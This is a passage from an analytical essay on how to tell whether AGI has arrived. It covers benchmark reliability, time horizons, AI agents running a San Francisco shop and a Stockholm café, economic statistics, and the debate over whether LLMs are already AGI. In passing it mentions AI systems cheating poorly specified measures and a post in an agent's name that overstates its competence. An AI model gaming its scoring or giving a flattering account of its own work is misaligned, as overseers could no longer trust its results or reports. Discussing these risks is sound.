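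So the 20 seconds is only an illustration. The drop from 50% to 80% is better supported, because METR fits its curve to data in that range, and it already shows how much a time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times what OpenAI finds in its own internal work and 41 times what Google finds.

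### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam instead tests reliability with questions that should take a person very little time or effort. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, began with social media posts showing silly mistakes by leading models. They used these and other examples to identify 23 basic skills, such as simple arithmetic and following an instruction not to do something, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain and that people could solve it without special knowledge. They checked too for "shock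 value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

The final benchmark has 544 questions covering 20 of the skills. They come in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The models answer without tools, so the harness makes little difference, unlike in ARC-AGI-3.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when they had several tries and one correct answer was enough. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of a question, the five averaged only 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score on this measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the smaller models scored only 18.6%, even though it could answer nearly all the questions given enough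 tries.

The 100% is a best-case score and the 85.8% measures consistency, and both accurately describe the same five models. A mathematician looking for a proof cares mostly about the best case, because one correct proof among a thousand failed attempts is enough if it can be checked. By contrast, someone who uses an AI to read the dosage on thousands of prescriptions needs consistency.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, ten in a row 74% and forty in a row 30%. A person with the same error rate would show the same decline. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which slows the decline, but the consistent score still depends on how many correct answers in a row the tester requires.

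Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. That makes sense if the models misperceive the picture, since longer reasoning won't correct a count of six mugs when the picture shows seven.

### Theorems and coffee mugs

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses the "jagged frontier". At their strongest, AI systems are now very capable. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says it then used Astra to formalize and verify the proof. Two months later, Astra's successor still answered some groups of elementary questions inconsistently.

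Expert skills are uneven too, but less so. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. People's skills also vary in this way, but a gap between proving theorems and dealing with mugs seems different.

One could argue that such a gap is typical of a language model. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, and anyone who can follow a proof can almost certainly count. A model's abilities depend on what its developers trained it on. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers, which is why coding and mathematics have improved so much. On this view, a model that excels where it had plenty of training and does poorly elsewhere has a very large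 collection of skills but lacks the general ability that would fill in the gaps. A true AGI would have no absurd failures, so we would know it had arrived when they disappeared.

Some evidence fits this argument. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was very strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may score higher. Few other tests from 2026 show such a large gap in people's favor.

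If the weaknesses come from how language models are built, models from different companies should also share them. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on published psychology experiments and finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. It attributes this to shared limitations, mainly that the models' judgments are too confident and vary too little. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model does badly on *CogGym* when its answers differ from people's, and those answers aren't necessarily wrong.

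The argument is also weaker when the failures are visual. A blind mathematician can't count the mugs in a photograph either, and nobody would conclude that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. If most of the remaining failures are perceptual, they may reflect limits in a model's vision more than in its ability to think. The comparison isn't perfect, because blind people know that they can't see the picture, while a model will often state the wrong number with confidence. About a quarter of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam also had nothing to do with visual perception.

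### Three replies

Defenders of current models can point out that people are uneven too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people everyday questions about cause and effect, such as where Chicago is after Ali, who was facing it, turns right. People got some of these wrong, and when they saw the same question again later, their answers were moderately consistent with their first ones, so at least some of the errors were not momentary lapses. People can also be less consistent than models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while one model did so about 90% of the time and eight others 100%.

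This reply shows that general intelligence can't require perfect consistency, since people would fail that test, but it doesn't show that models and people are uneven in the same way. A model's errors are troublesome largely because they are hard to predict from its other abilities, whereas people know roughly which mistakes to expect from a tired colleague and plan for them. These errors may surprise people less as they get used to AI, but someone would still have to catch them.

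Another reply is that the questions exaggerate the gap because they were selected to make models fail. A test made entirely of optical illusions would similarly make human vision look worse than it is. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that defeat leading models, so future versions may be even more selective.

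The filter was less severe than it sounds. Suppose each of the five models would get a certain question right 95% of the time. Together they had 20 tries, so the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Many questions that models nearly always answer correctly would therefore have qualified. Because of the selection, 85.8% probably understates how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. The selection is a much weaker reason to dismiss the failures themselves. Searching for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI is also how one would apply Chollet's stopping rule.

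The strongest reply is that the gap is closing. Better models are generally more consistent, and METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a trend similar to the one at 50%, because the 50% and 80% trends already resemble each other. In the table above, the 99% horizon is about 11 doublings shorter than the 50% one. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 40 months of progress, if the slope of the curve stays the same. The visual failures may take longer to fix or may just need different training. In either case, if developers can remove the absurd errors one group at a time, the absence of those errors won't prove that a system has become a new kind of thing.

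### Choosing a point on the curve

A marker would settle more if it had a natural threshold, one that didn't depend on someone's decision. METR's measure doesn't seem to have one. The 50% level is convenient for statistics, and a day or a week is a convenient length for people. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Nothing in that trend separates one kind of system from another. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so there is no single curve on which to set a threshold.

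People have read a threshold into the chart anyway. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists who cite the chart as proof that AGI is close, but points out that it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over.

Comparing models directly with people is more promising. Skilled people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so they have their own success curve. If a model's success rate stayed at or above theirs at every length, it would have no finite horizon relative to them, which would make a natural threshold. A comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the slope of Claude 4.5's curve had already more or less caught up with the slope of the human curve, though it also calls the trend in slopes noisy.

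But the human curve is poorly known. METR's timings use only successful attempts, and a paid tester who gives up after six hours might have finished in ten. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Also, a model that matched these testers would have matched freelancers doing self-contained software tasks without an experienced employee's background knowledge.

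A threshold of 100% would be too strict for Humanity's First Exam, because people make careless mistakes and would also miss it if the test were long enough. A fairer standard would be the consistency of a typical adult who answers the same questions and variants as many times as the models do. It would also be less arbitrary than 90% or 99%, because most definitions of AGI already compare AI with people, though someone would still have to choose the adults and the questions. Acceptable error rates also vary widely between jobs, so a system could meet this standard and still be too unreliable to read prescriptions, or fail it and still be good at finding proofs.

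## Holding a job as a marker: learning at work and economic effects

Since jobs differ so much in the errors they tolerate, one could test an AI by giving it a job instead of using benchmarks. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog amistrongeryet, says the key question about AI is whether it can "hold down a job". Jobs require abilities that puzzles and exams mostly don't test, such as noticing what needs doing and improving over months. If AI systems held enough jobs, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics.

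### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people do for pay. His lecture slides list examples such as receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

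A cleaner needs a body, so an AI could fail part of Nilsson's test simply because nobody had built a good enough robot. Developers could also pass the test without general intelligence by building a separate program for each job. To rule that out, Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do a job, which makes learning the job part of the test.

Bouchard, who had proposed using ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in a Turing test, suggested a version that needs no body. An AI would take the role of a remote office worker, communicate only through email, Slack and similar tools, and pass as human for about three months. In October 2025, Bouchard thought no existing system could do this competently.

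Bouchard's test requires an AI both to do the job and to pass as human, and an AI could fail the second part just by working too fast. The test would work better as a marker of AGI without that second part. Colleagues could know they were working with an AI, and reviewers could compare its work with a person's without knowing which was which. The test's three-month length seems more important. Employers expect a new employee to need less explanation over that time, and an AI that needed as much help in the twelfth week as in the first would not meet that expectation.

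Existing benchmarks mostly test shorter pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra and are weak evidence of what current models could do. Each project is also a separate commission, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could learn a job.

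### Why models don't learn on the job

A model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. One set of weights serves many users, so a change that taught the model one company's filing system would affect every other user and might reveal that company's secrets. Training on a little new material can also damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests whenever the weights changed.

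Users and developers get around this in several ways. A model can adapt to corrections in its context window, but the effect ends when the text leaves the window. The harness can save the model's notes to a file. These notes last longer but help only if the model wrote down the right thing and later looks it up. Retraining changes the weights, but developers do it on their own schedule, for all users at once, and usually with far more examples than one workplace provides.

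The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that notes may not be enough. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Some office work is like this. An editor may notice that a cut comes slightly too late but be unable to write a rule for it.

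However, much workplace knowledge can be written down, such as which client wants invoices in which format, and employees rely on notes for that too. An AI that works much faster and more cheaply than a person might also compensate for poor learning by trying many versions and checking them all. So it is unclear how much of a job requires lasting changes to the weights.

An experiment could help show whether an AI learns at work as people do. An employer would give an AI and several new employees the same video-editing job for three months, with the same manager and the same corrections. Nobody would upgrade the model during that time, since an upgrade could look like learning. Every two weeks, the AI and the employees would get new assignments, and reviewers would count how often each repeated a kind of mistake the manager had already corrected.

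At the end, the experimenter would give the same assignments to the AI that had done the job, an unused copy with that AI's notes, and an unused copy without them. If the copy with the notes did as well as the experienced AI, and the copy without them did much worse, everything the AI had learned would be in the notes. If the experienced AI did clearly better than the copy with the notes, it would have learned something that wasn't in them.

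This comparison would show where the learning was stored, but not whether it was good enough. To judge that, the experimenter would check whether the AI reduced its repeated mistakes as quickly as the employees did, and whether it applied a correction to cases that no note described. If it did both, its notes would be an adequate substitute for the purposes of the job, even with fixed weights.

### Patel's change of mind

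Learning is central to Goertzel's definition of AGI. Musser quotes Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. Both standards make it hard to call a system AGI just because its developers trained it on many jobs.

Patel had argued for about a year and a half that poor learning was holding models back at work. On November 13, 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind about timing. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

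The main reason was mathematics, where AI went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can often measure whether a new training method works. He also cites METR, which spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. He points to Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

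Patel thinks that models still can't do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor." Well-scoped coding is a small part of IT, which he puts at 1% of the economy. He predicts that AI will become very good at AI research first, and that this research will then produce systems that are general in the way people are. If he is right, AI could keep failing the employment test until quite late and then pass most of it within a year or so.

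Cindy Wu, one of the people Patel answers, objects that defining a good measure takes most of the effort, because a developer has to turn a vague goal into something a computer can score without the AI finding a way to cheat. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. He thinks people still do much better on the game measure. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest otherwise for small turn-based games, but doing well on those games did not make Astra able to work as a video editor. This is some reason to doubt that progress on Patel's measures will carry over to ordinary jobs as quickly as he expects.

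Ege Erdil, a researcher who appears in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Even so, he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### An AI that runs a shop

Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, has since given AI systems entire businesses to run. For Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it manages the shop through security cameras, email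 and a phone line.

The shop has lost money. Schäfer, drawing on Der Spiegel, reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left after about four months, a decline of about $38,000. Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, while the AI had cost about $26,000. If the AI's cost came out of the $100,000, it explains about two thirds of the decline, and the shop would have lost some $12,000 even if the AI had cost nothing.

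A loss in the first few months is weak evidence about the manager, because many new shops run by people also lose money and nobody ran a similar shop with a human in charge for comparison. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Luna's specific mistakes are better evidence of how well it manages than the shop's early losses.

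Some of Luna's mistakes were failures of judgment. Its original plan had no price tags, so customers would have had to phone it for prices. The employees ignored this and labeled the goods. Luna also charged $48 for a book with a regular price of $25 on the label underneath. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), compared the stock to white elephant gifts and had to buy a soda from Luna by phone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

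The best-documented failure began when Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna kept issuing warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee "much sooner".

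The policy was still in Luna's records, but Luna was not in the habit of checking them, so better storage would not have helped. A human manager who had written the rule would probably have remembered it by the third or fourth late arrival without consulting a file. One would expect roughly this weakness if Luna was using notes in place of learning.

Luna also needed a supervisor to get it to act in this episode. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, sees this as an example of agents' difficulty acting without direct prompts. In another example, Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told Der Spiegel that Luna had still not obtained a permit for the awning and the sign. He thought a human would have done so long ago.

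Carson and his colleagues also make up for some of Luna's errors. Carson told IEEE Spectrum that Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Luna has found room for local artists and traders and negotiates terms with them, which is part of the job.

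It is therefore hard to tell how much of the job the AI is doing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original premise as a business run "with no human input", but the shop depends on people who quietly correct the AI manager. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that driverless cars similarly get help from remote staff, so companies have partly moved the person to somewhere passengers can't see. A fair test of whether an AI can hold a job would have to count this human help.

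### A café with no stove

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had some of the same problems with a different model. It opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000 and a Google Gemini agent called Mona in charge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating. By May 12, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700.

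Mona's orders included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the context window, because Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of it. That would explain buying the same thing too often, but some of Mona's other decisions would have been bad ideas even with more memory. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of inventory, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

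The AI-run café still wasn't profitable in November. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days and that the AI's costs equaled or exceeded revenue on many days.

Two businesses are a small sample, and neither tests the strongest current models. Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra might remember the policy and notice the missing stove. But the cases show that a job can expose weaknesses that don't show in conversation. After 13 days, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, made sensible points about pricing, suppliers and the need to bring customers back, which suggested more competence than Luna had shown in running the shop.

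### What economic figures measure

If AI could do most jobs, companies should be able to produce much more with the same number of people, which would raise output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is the low end of its range over the past two years, so the release gives no sign of a sudden change.

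The timing limits what this figure can show. The third quarter ended on September 30, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, so even if every company had started using it immediately, it could have affected only four weeks of the quarter. Statisticians will also revise the figure, and a single quarter's result can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, raises a different problem, because building data centers adds to it even if they turn out to be useless. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that this construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money went on imports, which don't add to US output. Both figures cover the effects of data center spending and higher share prices, not what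 the AI produces. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI itself "debatable and not large."

Software is a better place to look for an effect, because programmers adopted AI early and the models are good at coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

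A bottleneck could produce that gap, because a large gain on one task can become a small gain for the whole job when the other tasks take as long as before. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and 64 to everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release then takes about 77 hours, and the team can produce about 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%. The split is chosen to match the result, and some of the extra code may have been worth little.

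It also suggests that an AI employee that could decide what to build, review it and take responsibility for the result would remove much of the bottleneck. Releases should then rise nearly as fast as the amount of code. If they did, that would be better evidence that AI can do whole jobs than another increase in code alone.

### Ability and adoption

Economic results depend on how many people use a system as well as on what it can do. Roughly:

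gain in output per hour ≈ share of work AI can do × share of that work for which firms use it × saving on that work

If AI can do 20% of all work, firms use it for a quarter of that work, and it saves half the labor each time, the gain is 20% × 25% × 50%, or 2.5%. A much more capable AI that can do half of all work would produce the same gain if firms used it for only a tenth of that work and it also saved half the labor. Nobody could tell from the total gain which system firms were using. Spread over five years, the gain would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth.

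A firm may hold back from using AI because the system is unreliable, because a law requires a human signature, or because nobody has reorganized the work. Only the first reason clearly concerns the system's ability. Surveys of AI use can help separate these reasons, but they don't capture everything. The computer scientist Ernest Davis adds that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over what a person did. For instance, a shop might do better with no manager's office and no telephone sales than with an AI in the manager's old role. Measuring human-level ability may therefore be a poor way to predict how useful a system will be or whom it will replace.

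Economic change can also come from systems that aren't general. A thousand narrow programs, each doing one job, could raise output a great deal even if none of them were the teachable machine Nilsson wanted.

### Would growth show a break?

In the same October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy argued that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies already have. He had looked in GDP figures for a jump from computers or smartphones and found none, because both spread slowly and improved in small steps. He sees AI as continuing a long process of automation, taking over a bit more work each year.

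Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would replace labor itself. A faster computer still needs someone to use it, but a system that could do any remote job would be more like a very large number of new workers. Karpathy replied that this assumes a sudden jump to a complete AGI. If systems keep arriving with gaps in their abilities, as they have so far, firms will have to find uses for them one at a time.

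The main question is whether the last important gaps will all close at about the same time. Continual learning is the most likely way for that to happen, since a system that could learn any job by doing it would not need a developer to prepare it for each one. Even then, licensing rules, physical work and customers' preferences would slow adoption. Karpathy's account seems to describe the record through 2026 well, but that record comes from systems that still lack this ability, so it is weak evidence about what would happen after they gained it.

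Growth would stay around 2% if Karpathy were right, but also if AI were having hardly any effect, so steady growth can't show that AGI has not arrived. A large acceleration would be harder to dismiss. At 2% a year an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 10% in about seven. The United States has grown at about 10% for several years running, but only while recovering from the Depression and mobilizing for the Second World War. If it did so again without either cause, most people would conclude that something fundamental had changed, even without an agreed definition of AGI.

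## The argument that language models are already AGI, and the argument that they never will be

US growth shows no such break. Some researchers see no reason to wait for one, because they think language models are already AGI. If they are right, most people missed the transition. Others think language models will never become AGI and that reaching it will take a system with a different design, in which case the transition is still ahead.

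### The argument that AGI has arrived

The best-known statement of the first position is a comment that Nature published in February 2026, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their argument, as Johnson describes it for UC San Diego and as the philosophy blog behind Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes it, goes roughly like this:

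1. Informally, a general intelligence is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain works or surpass people. No person is perfect or masters every field, so requiring either would disqualify everyone.
3. It does need enough breadth, meaning ability in domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. Clear cases show what counts as enough. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
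4. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Machines should face the same standard.
5. The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed. The second is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which we don't require of people because very few achieve it.
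6. Current LLMs meet the first two tiers. General intelligence is the best explanation of that record, so they have it.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning infers that it rained. That is a good inference until a neighbor mentions a burst water main, which would explain the water equally well. Critics can therefore deny that LLMs have the record in step 5, or look for another hypothesis that would explain it equally well.

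Chen and colleagues are right that people often ask more of a machine than of a person. Their move from step 1 to step 3 is weaker, because "almost all cognitive tasks" is a more demanding standard than strong performance in several domains. A model could have the breadth they describe and still be unable to do much of what an ordinary employee does, as Andon Labs' shop suggests.

### Parrots and lookup tables

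Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, including that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. They reply in part that all intelligence "must extract structure from correlational data" (quoted in *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial…*). This shows that learning from patterns is compatible with intelligence, but not that LLMs have extracted the right structure.

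It is also hard to say what counts as a new problem. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out that when data have very many dimensions, nearly everything a network does with a new input counts as going beyond its training examples. Suppose a network has seen 100 examples, each described by a single number. A new example falls outside their range only about 2% of the time. If a thousand independent numbers describe each example, the chance that a new one falls inside the range on all of them is (99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The effect is weaker in real data, because their features are related. Still, the claim that a network "only fills in gaps between things it has seen" is hard to check.

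The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection on Daily Nous. A large enough table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without having any intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just 20 words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, since the example shows that outputs alone can't define intelligence.

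He seems right about the definition. But Chen and colleagues mostly use behavior as evidence of intelligence, and a table that can't exist is a poor rival explanation for how a real system behaves. An LLM fits on ordinary computers, so it must produce its replies in a way that takes less space than storing them all. Maudlin answers that LLMs simply prove an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

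Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that we can explain what LLMs do without attributing intelligence to them. Engineers built the models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of word prediction, and that principle already explains what the models do. We have no such alternative explanation for what people do.

This explains how a model's weights came about, but not how a particular network gets from a problem to a proof. Leon Bergen concedes that researchers "lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged." Vannacci's standard would also rule out human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained human thought neuron by neuron. People would still be intelligent, so a complete account of the mechanism can't be enough to rule intelligence out.

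### Learning, goals and confidence

Another objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than LLMs do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but it applies to intelligence only if intelligence is skill, and Chollet defines it as the speed of acquiring skill. So the reply will mostly convince people who already think of intelligence as what a system can do.

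Critics also say that LLMs have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this reply was much too hasty. On one plausible view, a general intelligence has to form new goals when its situation changes and then pursue them. The oracle would be intelligent in some sense, but if step 1 covers the tasks that people do at work, it couldn't do many of them, because they consist of noticing what needs doing.

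People who argue that language models are already AGI answer the objection about hallucinations, or confident false statements, by noting that people also confidently assert false memories. But people usually have some idea of where their knowledge runs out. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input described the evidence as uncertain. The experiment shows why comparing error rates is not enough, although the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

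### A discovery or a choice of category

Some critics think that calling a language model AGI is a choice of label, not a claim that can be right or wrong. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, writes that he cannot see what AGI is, on this account, "beyond a category choice." He says we could call the system an AI, an AGI or a word processor, and the only question is which name helps us see it clearly. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and C-3PO.

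A commenter on Leiter Reports compares the debate to meeting aliens whose favorite pastime is staring at a rock. People could know everything about the staring and still argue forever about whether it was a game, because the word "game" would not fit.

The charge seems about half right. When astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006, the decision revealed nothing new about Pluto. But they had a reason for it, because they had recently found similar bodies that made the old category awkward. Likewise, researchers can discover what LLMs can do, but whether those abilities amount to AGI is partly a decision. Chen and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary."

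People can still make a bad choice about what to call AGI. Salvaggio worries that the name leads users to trust the judgment of a system that has none. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that AGI used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar settings, and that counting benchmark results as AGI abandons that idea.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AI has largely ignored. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean whatever the tests have in common. Researchers could make the question more empirical by looking for the same pattern in AI. But the measure describes differences within a population, and it is not obvious which population a language model belongs to, since a dozen versions from one company are hardly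 separate individuals.

### The claim that generality came in 2023

If language models are already AGI, they may have been for some time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made their case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023, when chatbots still made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compare the models of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it to do different kinds of work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect that, decades later, people will recognize the 2023 models as the first AGI.

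They list five kinds of generality: topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input such as text and images, and the ability to follow new instructions. They put special weight on the last. Earlier AI systems did what their engineers had trained them to do, but a language model can attempt a task that someone has just made up, such as finding pairs of words that are opposites and have the same number of letters.

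They see a real break between narrow and general systems, but they think intelligence increases smoothly above it and that apparent jumps often come from how tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives no partial credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 90% per digit it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. Arithmetic seems to appear suddenly, although the underlying skill improved steadily.

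This makes their claim easier to defend but less informative. If generality came with the first broad language models, calling a system AGI only distinguishes it from narrow programs such as chess engines. People who ask whether AGI has arrived usually want to know more than that.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suggest asking whether a critic would accept a system as AGI if it performed well enough. Some wouldn't, because they say a system must also work in a certain way to count. Vannacci's argument is close to this. Others predict that a certain kind of system won't perform well enough, and they would have to change their minds if it did. Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton mostly make predictions of this kind.

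### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who argued with Bouchard about ARC puzzles, researches how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* he sets a high bar for AGI, which would be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He thinks LLMs will never do this, even with image and video data, more reinforcement learning and better software around them. He does expect them to keep improving, and in June 2026 he compared them to chess engines, which get stronger every year but aren't going to take over the world.

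His reason is that LLMs lack what he calls the brain's "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The human cortex appears to be a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and its design has to fit in the genome. Humans used that same design to invent farming, science and computers. He argues that LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to what people already know but gives them no obvious way to go further.

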